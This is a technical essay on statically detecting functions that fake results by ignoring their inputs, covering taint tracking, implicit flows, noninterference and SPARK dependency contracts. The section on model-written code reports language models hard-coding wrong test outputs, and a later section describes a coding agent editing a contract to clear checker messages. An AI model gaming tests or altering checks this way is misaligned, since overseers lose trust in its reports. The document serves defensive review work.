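**No practical tool models every flow.** GitHub's CodeQL documentation mentions missing library summaries, aliasing, and behaviour determined only at run time as obstacles. Semgrep tracks taint by variable, not by object, so if `alias` and `results` are two names for one dictionary, it can miss the flow of a count stored under `alias` and returned from `results`. Both tools also mainly follow data, so they can miss cases where a parameter affects the return value only by determining which branch runs.

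In the honest version that counts suspicious transactions, data flows from the parameter to the return value only through `len(transactions)`, which the function divides by. If a security tool doesn't track data from a list to its length, perhaps because an attacker can do little with a length, the query lists even this honest function.

One reply is to loosen the query until it includes almost any conceivable flow. *WhyFlow* (2025), an interactive debugger for taint analysis, uses relaxed CodeQL queries that ignore the library models and show the largest possible set of flows. It also has a template for asking why an expected flow is missing, which is the question a reviewer has about an honest-looking scorer. In the sketch above, one more predicate in the module would do much of the work:

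```ql
  predicate isAdditionalFlowStep(DataFlow::Node a, DataFlow::Node b) {
    a.asExpr() = b.asExpr().getASubExpression()
  }
```

This passes taint from each part of an expression to the whole expression, so `len(transactions)`, `t.amount` and `riskmodel.predict(transactions)` all carry taint, with or without a summary. It does not cover `merchants.add(t.merchant)`, which changes `merchants` as a side effect. Covering that call would need another step that passes taint from a method's arguments to its object.

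If a function is still on the list, the premise is much easier to defend. But the loose query misses more fakes because it accepts any connection. A reviewer could run both versions and start with the functions that appear on both lists, reading each one's backward slice and checking it for aliases, unusual language features and calls into code that the tool didn't analyze. For the settings-file fake, that means reading four lines instead of seven.

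**Nothing relevant arrives as ambient input.** As with transactions that the caller has already saved to a database, the right data may reach the function by another route. Here it comes through an object field:

```python
class Scorer:
    def load(self, transactions):
        self.transactions = transactions

    def fraud_score(self, transactions):
        return min(100, len(self.transactions))
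```

If the program always first calls `load` with the same list, the score is genuine. The author may have forgotten to remove the parameter after a redesign.

A second search can use the ambient inputs as sources. GitHub's CodeQL groups sources into threat models that users can turn on or off. For Python, these include network data, local files, command-line arguments, environment variables, database reads and standard input, but only the network group is on by default. A reviewer would have to add object fields, global variables, the clock and the random-number generator. Ferrante and colleagues take a similar precaution by making each call in their graph depend on any shared variables that the called procedure uses, as well as on its parameters.

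If a complete search finds no path from an ambient input either, the function can compute its output only from literals. If the search finds a path, the reviewer has to trace where the stored data came from. For `Scorer`, the source is the real transactions, read through `load`, while for the settings-file fake it is a number that somebody typed into a file. Static analysis may not be able to trace the data further if another program wrote the file, so the reviewer may have to look at the file's history or ask its author.

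Ignoring a parameter is a mistake only if the task required the result to depend on it. Many functions correctly ignore a parameter. For example, `supports_currency(currency)` can correctly return `True` for every currency if a payment system accepts them all. Some parameters control only side effects, such as how much detail the function writes to a log. The query would list all of these functions, and further analysis of the code wouldn't rule them out, because their results don't depend on those parameters.

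Deciding whether a function should use its inputs requires information from outside the code. For `fraud_score`, the bank's request provides it. In other cases, the function's name, its documentation or other versions of the same function can help. A team can avoid relying on these clues by declaring in advance which inputs a result must use. Without a declaration, it makes sense to check only the functions that the task asked for, because a list of every function with no path from a parameter to the return value would include many that are meant to return a constant.

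The DMRG simulation in PRBench easily meets this requirement because the instructions prohibited hardcoded outputs. The source would be the simulation's results, and the sink would be the values in the plotted curves. If the simulation was supposed to save its results for a separate plotting script, the path from source to sink would have to pass through a file. A tool that examined only the plotting script would need to treat reads from that file as sources. Finding no path would be strong evidence of fabrication, provided the tool modelled the file-reading and plotting libraries correctly.

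## Branches that select a stored answer

Some fakes use their parameter only to decide which branch runs, an influence that taint-tracking tools can miss. Suppose the bank's test suite contains three customers, stored as the lists `QUIET_MONTH`, `TRIP_ABROAD` and `STOLEN_CARD`, with expected scores of 12, 55 and 91:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    if transactions == QUIET_MONTH:
        return 12
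    if transactions == TRIP_ABROAD:
        return 55
    if transactions == STOLEN_CARD:
        return 91
    return 87
```

This is special-casing, in which a function checks for particular inputs, usually those in the tests, and returns a stored answer for each. The function passes all three tests and returns 87 for every other customer. Its four return values are literals, so no data from the argument reaches the result. But the result changes with the argument, so the function is not input-independent. It is still a hardcoded substitution, like the table of stored compiler outputs in SpecBench.

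### Special-casing in model-written code

Language models write branches like these. In their paper on *COBALT*, a method for training models to revise their code over several turns, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a test is wrong. They swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming-contest problems, so that both tests required a wrong answer. A model wrote a program, received the result of one failing test, and revised the program, up to eight times. It could not edit the tests.

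The researchers collected the revisions that made a program pass the incorrect test that had just been shown, while still passing all the correct tests available for feedback. GPT-5 sorted these revisions into categories, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples. One category was hard coding, where the revised program contains the test's input and its incorrect output, for example in an `if` statement.

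| Model | Hard-coded | All revisions collected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 9 | 61 | 15% |
| after reinforcement learning | 40 | 196 | 20% |
| with wrong tests added to the training | 23 | 119 | 19% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73 | 229 | 32% |
| after reinforcement learning | 435 | 855 | 51% |
| with wrong tests added to the training | 15 | 85 | 18% |

In an earlier comparison of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Chen and colleagues describe hard coding as relatively rare. Most models more often reinterpreted the problem so that the wrong test seemed right. But the trained Qwen3 model hard-coded the answer in about half of its collected revisions. Training that rewarded passing tests made this behaviour more common in both small models, and training on examples with wrong tests reduced it.

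These shares are not rates for ordinary programming, because the researchers made the tests impossible to pass honestly and the table includes only revisions in which a model gave in to a wrong test. The trained Qwen3 model made about 23,500 revisions (184 problems, 16 attempts at each, eight revisions per attempt), and the 435 hard-coded ones are around 2% of them.

One example from the study is a function that checks whether a number is prime. After a test wrongly demanded `True` for 0, the model added these lines near the top:

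```python
if n == 0:
    return True
```

The rest of the function still computed the answer correctly for most numbers. A few lines later, the program contained `if n == 3: return True`. That branch is correct, because 3 is prime and the next line rejects all multiples of 3. The two branches have the same syntax tree apart from one digit, so a lint rule can't report the illegitimate branch without also reporting the legitimate one, unless it can check whether a number is prime.

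### Control dependence and implicit flow

A tool that slices backwards from `return 12` and follows only data dependence stops immediately because that statement reads no variables. To find the influence of `transactions`, the tool also has to follow control dependence. A statement is control dependent on a branch condition if one outcome guarantees that the statement runs and another lets the program skip it.

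In the lookup version of `fraud_score`, `return 12` is control dependent on the comparison with `QUIET_MONTH`. The last line, `return 87`, runs only if all three comparisons fail, even though it isn't indented under any `if`. It is control dependent on the comparison with `STOLEN_CARD`, which the program reaches only if the two earlier comparisons have failed. A tool has to use the control-flow graph to find this chain, because indentation doesn't show it.

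Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, used the same idea to decide whether a program could reveal confidential data. They distinguish two ways information can flow from a variable `x` to a variable `y`. In an explicit flow, the operation that carries the information runs regardless of the value of `x`, as in `y = x + 1`. In an implicit flow, a statement copies some other value into `y`, and `x` determines whether that statement runs. Here, `x` is the list of transactions, `y` is the result and the other value is a literal such as 12.

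Denning and Denning assume that a literal carries no information about any other object. That is true of the 12 itself, which is the same for every customer. But someone who sees the function return 12 can infer that the customer's transactions match `QUIET_MONTH`, because the function returns 12 only when they do.

An assignment can even reveal information by not running. Suppose `x` is either 0 or 1:

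```python
y = 1
if x == 0:
    y = 0
```

At the end, `y` always equals `x`. If `x` is 1, the program skips the assignment inside the `if`, but `y` still reveals the value of `x`. An analysis that tracks only executed statements would have nothing to record in that run. A static analysis can examine both branches.

### Noninterference and a rule for branches

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes it in terms of security domains, parts of a system with different access rights. One domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what is later visible to the other. Volpano and Smith, in *A Type-Based Approach to Program Security*, apply noninterference to programs whose inputs and outputs have security levels. They require that changing only higher-level inputs never changes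 a lower-level output.

Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, gives a version with two levels, high for private variables and low for public ones. If the program runs from any two starting memories that agree on all low variables, and both runs finish, the final memories must also agree on all low variables. Marking `transactions` as high, and the result and everything else the function reads as low, gives the definition of input-independence. The two runs then have the same r but may have different lists, and the condition is f(a, r) = f(b, r). The lookup violates it, since `QUIET_MONTH` gives 12 and `STOLEN_CARD` gives 91.

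A type system can check this condition without running anything. Ordinary type systems stop a program from adding a number to a list, for example. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, use security levels as types. Their rule for conditionals is:

```
e : τ      c1 : τ cmd      c2 : τ cmd
-------------------------------------
    if e then c1 else c2 : τ cmd
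```

The lines above the bar are requirements and the line below is the conclusion. Here τ (tau) is a security level, `e` is the condition, and `c1` and `c2` are the branches. Code of type `τ cmd` assigns only to variables at level τ or higher.

Here is how the rule applies to a shortened lookup that stores its answer in a variable:

```python
if transactions == QUIET_MONTH:
    score = 12
else:
    score = 87
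```

1. The reviewer marks `transactions` as high and `score` as low.
2. The condition reads `transactions`, so its level is high. The type system allows a low expression to count as high, but not the reverse.
3. The rule then requires both branches to have the type `high cmd`, so they may assign only to high variables.
4. Both branches assign to `score`, which is low, so the type system rejects the code.

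The assignment `score = 12` is unacceptable only because of the condition, since 12 is not private. The rule only restricts which variables the branches may assign to and does not change the level of `score`. A tool that infers levels instead of checking declared ones would raise `score` to high, meaning that the result may depend on the transactions.

Volpano and colleagues prove that any program their rules accept satisfies noninterference. The proof compares two runs that start with the same values in their low variables. If a condition is low, it reads only low variables, so both runs take the same branch. If a condition is high, the runs may take different branches, but the rules let neither branch change a low variable. In both cases, the low variables still have the same values in both runs afterwards. So if a version of `fraud_score` passes with `transactions` high and the result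 low, its result does not depend on `transactions`.

Code that fails the type check may or may not depend on its input. *Implicit Flows*, by King, Hicks and colleagues, gives the example of a secret condition whose branches both assign 1 to the same public variable. The variable is always 1, but the type system still rejects the program. The fake function that returns 87 from both branches of an `if` has the same structure, so this analysis finds a flow and leaves the function off a list of suspects. Constant propagation and Sonar's rule for invariant returns both catch it.

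Impossible branches cause the same problem. Denning and Denning describe a program that checks whether `x` is 0 and, inside that branch, makes an assignment only if `x` is not 0. The assignment can never run, but their method counts its flow anyway. Putting `score = len(transactions)` in such a branch would make a constant function appear to depend on its input.

### What each analysis puts on the list

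Many honest functions also return only literals. This validator checks that a list contains no zero or negative amounts:

```python
def is_valid(transactions):
    for t in transactions:
        if t.amount <= 0:
            return False
    return True
```

Like the lookup, it has no data path from the parameter to the return value. A reviewer who lists functions without a path therefore gets different results depending on which flows the tool follows:

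| Function | Ignores its input | Explicit flows only | Explicit and implicit flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return 87` | yes | listed | listed |
| 87 from both branches | yes | listed | not listed |
| lookup of three test inputs | no | listed | not listed |
| `is_valid` | no | listed | not listed |

An analysis that follows only explicit flows flags all three fakes, but it also flags the validator, which is not a fake. Adding implicit flows clears both the validator and the lookup. This is correct under the definition of input-independence, because both results depend on the list, but it means that the more accurate dependence analysis misses the lookup, which is a fake.

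The explicit analysis also depends on how the author wrote the code. Replacing the validator's body with `return all(t.amount > 0 for t in transactions)` keeps the behaviour the same but creates a data path, because `all` computes its answer from the comparisons. The lookup can change in the same way:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    try:
        return STORED_SCORES[fingerprint(transactions)]
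    except KeyError:
        return 87
```

If a tool treats a dictionary key as part of the data that determines the retrieved value, it reports an explicit flow here. The function still returns one of the same three stored scores or the same default.

A reviewer can run both analyses and compare the lists. If a function is only on the explicit list, its parameter can affect the result only by choosing branches. This is normal for a function that returns true or false but less common for one that is supposed to return any integer from 0 to 100, so the return type can help the reviewer decide which functions to read first. The return type alone doesn't show that a function is wrong, because a bank might want four risk bands and assign them with a few `if` statements.

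The conditions provide better evidence. A risk band normally covers a range, as in `total > 5000`, while the lookup compares the whole list with one exact value. If that value also appears in the test files, the function is worth a close look. However, a sensible test suite for prime numbers will include 3, so the legitimate `if n == 3` would match too. The programmer can also replace the exact comparison with a condition that looks more general, such as a list length of 14 combined with a first payment of 1,250.

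In a category they call logic overfitting, Chen and colleagues found revisions that contain no stored answer. In one of these, a wrong test paired the input `2 2` with the expected output `1 1`. The model added a step that shifts every input so that its smallest number becomes 1. The smallest number in a valid input is always 1, so the step changes nothing there and exists only to pass the wrong test. Because the step is ordinary arithmetic on the input, a search for missing data paths would not flag it.

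### The cost of following branches

King and colleagues measured how many false alarms implicit flows add in security work. They used JLift, which extends the type checker of Jif, a version of Java with security levels, to whole programs. JLift also gives the current position in the program a security level. This level becomes high inside a branch with a secret condition, and JLift raises an alarm if the program assigns to a public variable there. They ran JLift on three login methods from an SSH library and three routines from the cryptography library Bouncy Castle, then checked by hand whether each reported path could actually run.

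| Cause of the alarm | Alarms | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit flow | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| Implicit flow, ordinary branch | 46 | 14 | 30% |
| Implicit flow, exception | 824 | 711 | 86% |

The 711 in the last row is the total of 725 false alarms minus the 14 from ordinary branches. King and colleagues list 706 for exceptions, which also rounds to 86%. The overall rate ranged from 43% for password login to 97% for the MD5 hashing routine.

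Exceptions matter so much because almost any line of Java can throw one, for example by dereferencing a null reference. If that happens in a branch that depends on secret data, the crash reveals which branch the program took. In a search for fakes, counting these flows would hide nearly every fake that touches its parameter. For example, if a caller passes `None` to the version that logs `len(transactions)` and then returns 87, `len` raises an exception and the function never reaches `return 87`. An analysis that counts exceptions would therefore record an implicit flow from `transactions` to the result.

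The definition of input-independence compares only calls that return normally, so a reviewer can ignore exceptions that end the call. Exceptions that the function catches still matter because they can determine which answer it returns, as `KeyError` does in the dictionary version. Smith gives a Java program that uses caught exceptions to copy an entire secret number, one bit at a time. If a bit is 0, an array access throws an exception, which makes the program skip the line that would have recorded a 1.

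Without those exceptions, most implicit flows would come from ordinary branches, where the false-alarm rate was 30%. That rate is based on only 46 alarms in security code. In a search for fakes, each false alarm reports a connection that doesn't exist, which could keep a constant function off the list.

In *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) tracked information flows in 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems while the programs ran. They labeled each sensitive value, and over time the labels spread to more and more data, which researchers call label creep. Tracking implicit flows increased label creep by over 40%, and ignoring them reduced the number of tracked operations by a factor of 2.5.

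Explicit flows were enough to find most of the security problems. Some privacy leaks in web pages also required implicit flows from branches that ran. None required flows from branches that did not run, like the skipped assignment in the example with `x` and `y`. The programs were not a representative sample, and the results don't carry over directly to fakes. In many of the problems, an attacker's text reached a dangerous command, which is naturally an explicit flow. A validator, by contrast, exists to turn its input into a choice between two literals.

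The runtime overhead also doesn't apply directly to static analysis, which never runs the program. But label creep has a static counterpart. The more values a tool marks as dependent on the input, the more likely it is to mark a fake's result too.

### How many bits reach the output

The lookup and the validator both depend on their input, and quantitative information flow measures how much of that input reaches the result. It uses bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a function is deterministic and everything except the input is held fixed, someone who sees the output learns only which of the k possible outputs occurred, which is at most log₂ k bits.

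| Function | Possible outputs | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| `return 87` | 1 | 0 |
| `is_valid` | 2 | 1 |
| lookup of three test inputs | 4 | 2 |
| honest `fraud_score` | 101 | about 6.7 |

The lookup can carry twice as much information as the honest validator, so any threshold high enough to reject the lookup would also reject every function that returns only true or false. A higher count doesn't rule out a fake either. If the author stored answers for 100 test customers, each with a different score other than 87, the lookup would have 101 possible outputs and the same maximum information as the honest version.

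Smith discusses a similar difficulty in security. A password checker can't satisfy noninterference because it has to reveal whether a password is correct, and each rejection eliminates one possibility. This small leak is acceptable because it is part of the checker's job. But it is hard to write a policy that permits small leaks without letting a malicious program exploit them. A bit count measures the size of a flow, not whether the task requires it.

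The maximum also does not account for how often each output occurs. If the four outputs of the lookup were equally likely, each call would reveal 2 bits, but real customers will almost never match a test list exactly. The average information per call is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the outputs, where p is each output's probability. If each of the three lists turns up once in a million calls, the average is about 0.00006 bits.

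The average number of bits that a function's output reveals about its input doesn't reliably distinguish a lookup from a real computation. A real score would usually reveal far more than the lookup, but a correct function that detects a rare event can reveal even less. If `is_stolen(card)` correctly returns `True` for one card in a million, it reveals only about 0.00002 bits per call. Calculating the average also requires a realistic distribution of inputs, which the code doesn't contain.

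A bit count alone can't distinguish fake code from honest code, but it can reveal a mismatch with the request. If the bank asked for a score that can take any value from 0 to 100 and the function can return only four numbers, the reviewer should ask why.

### A real dependence with no relation to fraud

An author can provide a genuine data path with very little work:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
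    return 80 + len(transactions) % 10
```

The expression `% 10` keeps the last digit of the list's length, so the score is always between 80 and 89. Data flows explicitly from `transactions` to the result, with no stored answers or branches. The ten possible outputs can carry up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, more than the lookup or the validator can.

The score is unrelated to fraud. A customer with seven grocery purchases gets 87, while a customer with ten large payments from a stolen card gets 80. If the thief makes one more payment, the score rises to 81, and after nine more it returns to 80.

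A narrower question exposes this particular version. If x stands for the amounts and countries, with the length of the list held fixed, the function ignores x. But the author can include those too:

```python
from zlib import crc32

def fraud_score(transactions):
    return crc32(repr(transactions).encode()) % 101
```

Here `repr` turns the list into text and `crc32` computes a checksum, a number that normally changes if any character changes. If the text includes every amount and country, each of them can affect the score. The function can return all 101 scores, so its output can carry up to 6.7 bits, the same maximum as the genuine version. But the score it gives the bank is effectively unrelated to the risk.

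A correct function's output must therefore depend on its input, unless the task's correct answer is a constant, but this dependence doesn't make a function correct. Finding it rules out only the claim that the function ignores its input. Checking whether the function computes the right answer requires a specification of that answer, or tests on fresh inputs with known answers, for which the lookup would return 87 every time.

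## Declaring and checking which inputs a result must use

Slicing and taint tracking can show that `fraud_score` has no path from its transactions to its result, but a reviewer still has to work out whether the bank wanted one. Some tools let the bank list in advance the inputs that the result must depend on, and then compare this list with the code.

### Relations between inputs and outputs

Researchers first used information-flow analysis mainly to look for security leaks. Bergeretti and Carré (1985), in *Information-flow and data-flow analysis of while-programs*, applied it to ordinary programming mistakes. A while-program contains only assignments, `if` statements and `while` loops, one after another or nested. For each piece of such a program, the analysis computes a set of pairs. The pair (v, w) means that the value of `v` before the code runs may affect the value of `w` afterwards.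 A tool can build the set for a whole program from the sets for its parts:

- **Assignment.** `w = e` pairs every variable in `e` with `w`, and every variable other than `w` with itself.
- **Sequence.** `A` followed by `B` has the pair (v, w) if `A` has (v, u) and `B` has (u, w) for some variable `u`.
- **Branch.** An `if` has all the pairs from both branches. It also pairs every variable in the condition with every variable that either branch assigns.
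- **Loop.** The tool applies the branch and sequence rules repeatedly until no new pairs appear.

Suppose a program runs `n = len(transactions)` and then `score = 87`. The first line pairs `transactions` with `n`, but neither line pairs anything with `score`, so the score does not depend on the transactions. If the code instead sets `score` to 12 or 87 depending on whether the list equals `QUIET_MONTH`, the branch rule adds the pair (`transactions`, `score`).

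Another relation connects each statement to the outputs it may affect. A statement that affects no output, such as `n = len(transactions)` here, is ineffective. The same analysis therefore finds both the unused input and the code that only appears to use it. It also finds the `suspicious` counter, which is used only to update itself and which ordinary liveness analysis misses.

### A rule that every function must use its inputs

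SPARK is a restricted version of the Ada programming language for software that must be highly reliable. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) date it to 1988 and expand the name to "SPADE Ada Kernel". SPARK's original checking tool, the Examiner, used flow relations based on Bergeretti and Carré's paper. That paper is an appendix to the tool's user manual, Altran Praxis' *Examiner UM* (2011).

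A procedure can have several outputs, so programmers listed the inputs to each one in a `derives` annotation. Functions never had this annotation, because the Examiner required a function's return value to depend on all of its inputs. A SPARK version of `return 87` would have broken this rule even without a contract, and the Examiner would have reported (as flow error 50) that the result "is not derived from the imported value(s) of" the parameter.

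The Examiner reports flow error 50 when an annotation declares a dependence that the code lacks. The message begins with three exclamation marks because the error applies to every path through the program. If the code has a dependence that the annotation leaves out, the message begins with three question marks because the path responsible may never run. The Examiner over-approximates dependences, so only the absence of a dependence is certain.

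The check was not optional. ISO/IEC (2011) list information-flow analysis among the checks that a program had to pass to be valid SPARK.

### The contract for `fraud_score`

SPARK's current tool is GNATprove, from the company AdaCore, and the annotation is now `Depends`. AdaCore's *SPARK 2014 Rationale* (2014) introduces it with a procedure that doubles and swaps two numbers, where `X => Y` reads as "X depends on Y". The output can also be a function's result, according to the grammar in GCC's *Pragma Depends*, so the bank can write:

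```ada
function Fraud_Score (Transactions : Transaction_List) return Score
  with Global  => null,
       Depends => (Fraud_Score'Result => Transactions);
```

`Global => null` means the function may not read or write global variables. The `Depends` line means the result depends on `Transactions`.

GNATprove has separate categories for errors, warnings and check messages. AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output* explains that programmers must fix errors before the analysis can proceed, and can suppress warnings. Check messages report possible problems with a program's correctness. Programmers can't suppress them like warnings but can justify them one at a time. The classes below come from AdaCore's *Messages reported by Flow Analysis*:

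| Problem | Class |
|---|---|
| a function has side effects | error |
| `Depends` lists an input that the output doesn't use | check |
| `Depends` leaves out an input that the output may use | check |
| `Global` leaves out a variable | check, or error if critical |
| a parameter is never used | warning |
| a statement has no effect on the outputs | warning |

So a mismatch with `Depends` is neither an error nor a warning, while an unused parameter is only a warning.

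**The bare version.** The wording of GNATprove's messages takes some getting used to. "Missing dependency" means that the contract lacks a dependence found in the code, and "incorrect dependency" means that the contract has one that the code lacks. The forum question *self dependency in spark 2014* shows both. Its procedure always sets `MyBool` to false, but its contract makes the new value depend on the old one. GNATprove reported `incorrect dependency "MyBool => MyBool"` and `missing dependency "null => MyBool"`, where `null => MyBool` means that no output uses `MyBool`. For a body that contains only `return 87`, the corresponding messages would be:

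```
medium: incorrect dependency "Fraud_Score'Result => Transactions"
medium: missing dependency "null => Transactions"
```

GNATprove should also warn that the parameter is unused.

**The read-and-log version.** Writing to a log is a side effect, so GNATprove rejects this function with an error. It would reject an honest function that writes a log line too. The programmer can use the `Side_Effects` aspect, which AdaCore's *SPARK User's Guide* includes, or turn the function into a procedure:

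```ada
procedure Score_Fraud (Transactions : Transaction_List;
                       Result       : out Score)
  with Global  => (In_Out => Log),
       Depends => (Result => Transactions,
                   Log    =>+ Transactions);
```

(The `+` means that the new log also depends on the old one.) Suppose the body logs the number of transactions and sets `Result` to 87. It satisfies the contract for `Log` but not for `Result`, so GNATprove reports an incorrect dependency for `Result => Transactions`. There is no unused-parameter warning, because the body uses the parameter. The log line satisfied the lint rules, but it doesn't satisfy the contract for `Result`, because the contract treats the log and the score as separate outputs.

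GNATprove accepts the version that looks up the three test customers. According to AdaCore, `Depends` constrains control flow as well as data flow, so comparing `Transactions` with the stored lists makes the result depend on it.

The contract also catches the fake that takes its score from a settings file, if the code represents the file as global state. The function then reads global state, which `Global => null` forbids, and its result doesn't depend on the transactions.

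### Functions without a contract

GNATprove doesn't require contracts. AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts* explains that if a function has no `Depends`, GNATprove generates one in which every output depends on every input. It uses this contract to analyse the function's callers but issues no message if the function's own body has fewer dependences. Without a written contract, the bare fake therefore gets only the unused-parameter warning. GNATprove continues after warnings by default, but AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* describes a setting that makes it stop.

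The generated contracts also let a fake pass when only the top-level function has a written one. Suppose `Base_Score` is in another package and has no `Depends`:

```ada
function Base_Score (T : Transaction_List) return Score is
begin
   return 87;
end Base_Score;

function Fraud_Score (Transactions : Transaction_List) return Score is
begin
   return Base_Score (Transactions);
end Fraud_Score;
```

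GNATprove assumes that the result of `Base_Score` depends on `T`, so `Fraud_Score` appears to satisfy the bank's contract. The only sign of a problem is a warning about `T`, and that warning would disappear if the helper were rewritten as a procedure with one log line.

The Examiner would have reported `Base_Score` directly, because it checked every function against all of its inputs. It also prevented a similar problem with procedures. Altran Praxis describes a helper that computes one output from `X` and another from `Y`, called by a procedure whose annotation claims that both outputs depend on both inputs. If the Examiner had assumed that each of the helper's outputs depended on both inputs, it would have accepted the false claim. It therefore rejected any call from a procedure with a `derives` annotation to a procedure without one.

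But writing so many contracts takes work. Altran Praxis itself recommended leaving out `derives` annotations near the top of a large program if they were too long and complex to be useful. A bank that uses GNATprove to catch fakes should require a `Depends` contract on every helper that contributes to the score.

### Dependency lists for C, Rust and Python

Frama-C is a platform for analysing C programs. Programmers write contracts for it in a language called ACSL, which has a `\from` clause that looks similar to `Depends`:

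```c
/*@ assigns \result \from amounts[0 .. n-1], n; */
int fraud_score(const int *amounts, int n);
```

A `\from` clause lists the inputs that a result may depend on, but the function doesn't have to use any of them. A function that always returns 87 depends on none of them, so it satisfies the clause.

Frama-C's functional-dependency analysis is more useful here because it computes the list from the code. For `return 87`, it gives `\result FROM \nothing`. If the function also prints the number of payments, the output stream gets its own entry and the result's stays the same. The analysis includes branch conditions, so the lookup's result depends on the amounts. The source code in OCaml's *package frama-c* includes a module for these control dependences, which finds which statement would come next if a given statement did nothing.

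The dependency analysis first needs a separate analysis of the values that variables and pointers can have. This takes more computation but lets the dependency analysis skip branches that can't run. As with whole-program constant propagation, the results hold only for the calls that Frama-C analysed.

A tool for Rust can get more information from a function's signature, the line that gives its parameter and return types. Rust's ownership rules distinguish references that only allow reading (`&T`) from those that allow changes (`&mut T`). *Modular Information Flow through Ownership* (Crichton, Patrignani and colleagues, 2021) describes Flowistry, a system that uses this information to analyse a call without the called function's source code. Suppose `fraud_score` passes a number to `log_count` and then returns 87. The signature of `log_count` shows that it can't change any of the caller's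 local variables, so the call can't make the score depend on the transactions. Weiser's slicing method couldn't rule this out without the logger's source code.

Crichton and colleagues prove that Flowistry is sound by showing that a form of noninterference holds in a formal model of Rust. This requires the analysis to take branch conditions into account. They also found that the flows Flowistry derived from signatures were identical to those from whole-program analysis in 94% of cases from large Rust codebases.

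This is good precision for a method that doesn't analyze the bodies of called functions, but fakes may be concentrated in the other 6%. The signature `fn base_score(transactions: &[Transaction]) -> u8` is the same whether the body computes a score or returns 87, so an analysis that uses only the signature must assume the result depends on the transactions. A reviewer who has the source code should therefore use whole-program analysis for the helpers.

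In *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*, Urban and Müller set out to find input data that a program never uses. They were concerned about data-science programs that accidentally ignore some of their data and produce plausible but wrong results. Ferreira, who later reimplemented their analysis, gives the example of an influential 2010 economics paper by Reinhart and Rogoff, in which a programming error left out data from five countries.

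In Urban and Müller's framework, a program doesn't use an input if changing that input alone never adds or removes a possible outcome. This matters for programs that use random numbers. For example, the earlier function `(len(transactions) + random.randint(0, 100)) % 101` doesn't use the list by this definition, although its output depends on the list once the seed is fixed.

The analysis counts a branch condition as used only if the branch can affect the outcome. Here, `country` is in a condition but has no effect on the score:

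```python
def fraud_score(transactions, country):
    score = min(100, len(transactions))
    if country != "GB":
        country = "GB"
    return score
```

Perhaps the programmer meant to change `score` inside the branch. An unused-parameter rule wouldn't report `country`, but this analysis would. Urban and Müller's prototype, Lyra, handles a subset of Python. Ferreira built a version for Infer, Facebook's static analyser, and reports that it found such errors effectively in the same benchmark. This is evidence that the method works on known examples, but it doesn't show how often the method raises false alarms on ordinary code.

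The table shows how each approach handles two of the fakes when it has access to the function's full source code:

| Approach | Meaning of the list | `return 87` | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner, functions | result must use every input | reports | accepts |
| GNATprove with `Depends` | result uses exactly these inputs | reports | accepts |
| ACSL `\from` | result may use only these inputs | accepts | accepts |
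| Frama-C dependencies | computed from the code | lists no inputs | lists the input |
| Flowistry | computed from the code | finds no flow | finds a flow |
| Input data usage | computed from the code | input unused | input used |

### From a suspicion to a violation

A warning about an unused parameter is only grounds for suspicion, since the parameter may be a harmless leftover. If the bank declares in a `Depends` contract that the score depends on the transactions, and someone else writes a body that ignores them, that body violates the contract.

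The contract also supports the premises a reviewer needs before calling a function a fake. `Depends` records that the task requires the result to use the parameter. `Global => null` rules out the right data arriving through a global variable. SPARK leaves out language features that are hard to verify, so it is more reasonable to assume that the tool has modelled every flow.

If a function is supposed to ignore a parameter, the contract can state that too. A payment system that accepts every currency could use:

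```ada
function Supports_Currency (Currency : Currency_Code) return Boolean
  with Depends => (Supports_Currency'Result => null,
                   null => Currency);
```

AdaCore's *Subprogram Contracts* explains that a `null` input list means the output depends on no input value. With such declarations, a checker doesn't need to exempt every callback and interface method the way many lint rules do.

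### When the author can change the contract

These checks depend on who writes the contract. A coding agent that writes the whole package can leave out `Depends` or write `Fraud_Score'Result => null`, which accurately describes the fake. It might do this without intending to deceive. GNATprove's "incorrect dependency" message seems to describe an error in the contract, so an agent told to clear all messages may change the contract and leave the body alone.

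This is easier to prevent in Ada, where a function's declaration and contract normally go in one file and its body in another. The bank can give the agent write access only to the body file and run GNATprove with its own copy of the contract.

The author of the body can still bypass the check. GNATprove doesn't analyse a body marked `SPARK_Mode => Off`, but it relies on the function's written contract when it analyses callers. A programmer can also justify a check message with an annotation. The Examiner allowed similar waivers, and in the example in Altran Praxis's manual, the waiver for an unused parameter reads "Y not used at present". For audits, the Examiner had an option that ignored the waivers and showed the original messages.

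NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* refers to a process step called "Review Diagnostic Justifications". To catch fakes, the reviewer must be someone other than the author and should also look for bodies that GNATprove didn't analyse.

### When the result only appears to use the input

Even a contract that the author can't change requires very little of the computation. The analysis verifies that all computed results "participate in some way in the program's eventual output" (McCormick and Chapin, 2015, *Dependency Contracts*). Those results don't have to contribute anything useful, so even an expression that multiplies the input's length by zero, such as `87 + 0 * Transactions'Length`, meets the bank's contract.

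AdaCore's guide to writing contracts contains a similar case, though not as a warning. Its procedure `Set_Global_Conditionally` takes a Boolean `X`, and its contract states that the package's state depends on `X`. In one version, the body is:

```ada
if X then
   Set_Global;
else
   Set_Global;
end if;
```

`Set_Global` sets the same variable to `True` whatever the value of `X`, but AdaCore reports that GNATprove still verifies its contract. A fake function that returned 87 from both branches of an `if` would pass in the same way.

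`Depends` also applies to whole parameters. The bank can require the score to depend on `Transactions` but can't require it to depend on the amounts specifically, so a function that uses only the length of the list passes. If the bank passed the amounts and countries as separate parameters, the checksum version would still satisfy the contract because it uses both.

Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024) point out that existing formal methods establish only whether a program uses an input, so they propose measuring how much each input affects the outcome. Developers can then compare the measurements with what they expect. If the payment amounts had almost no effect on a fraud score, the bank would have a reason to investigate.

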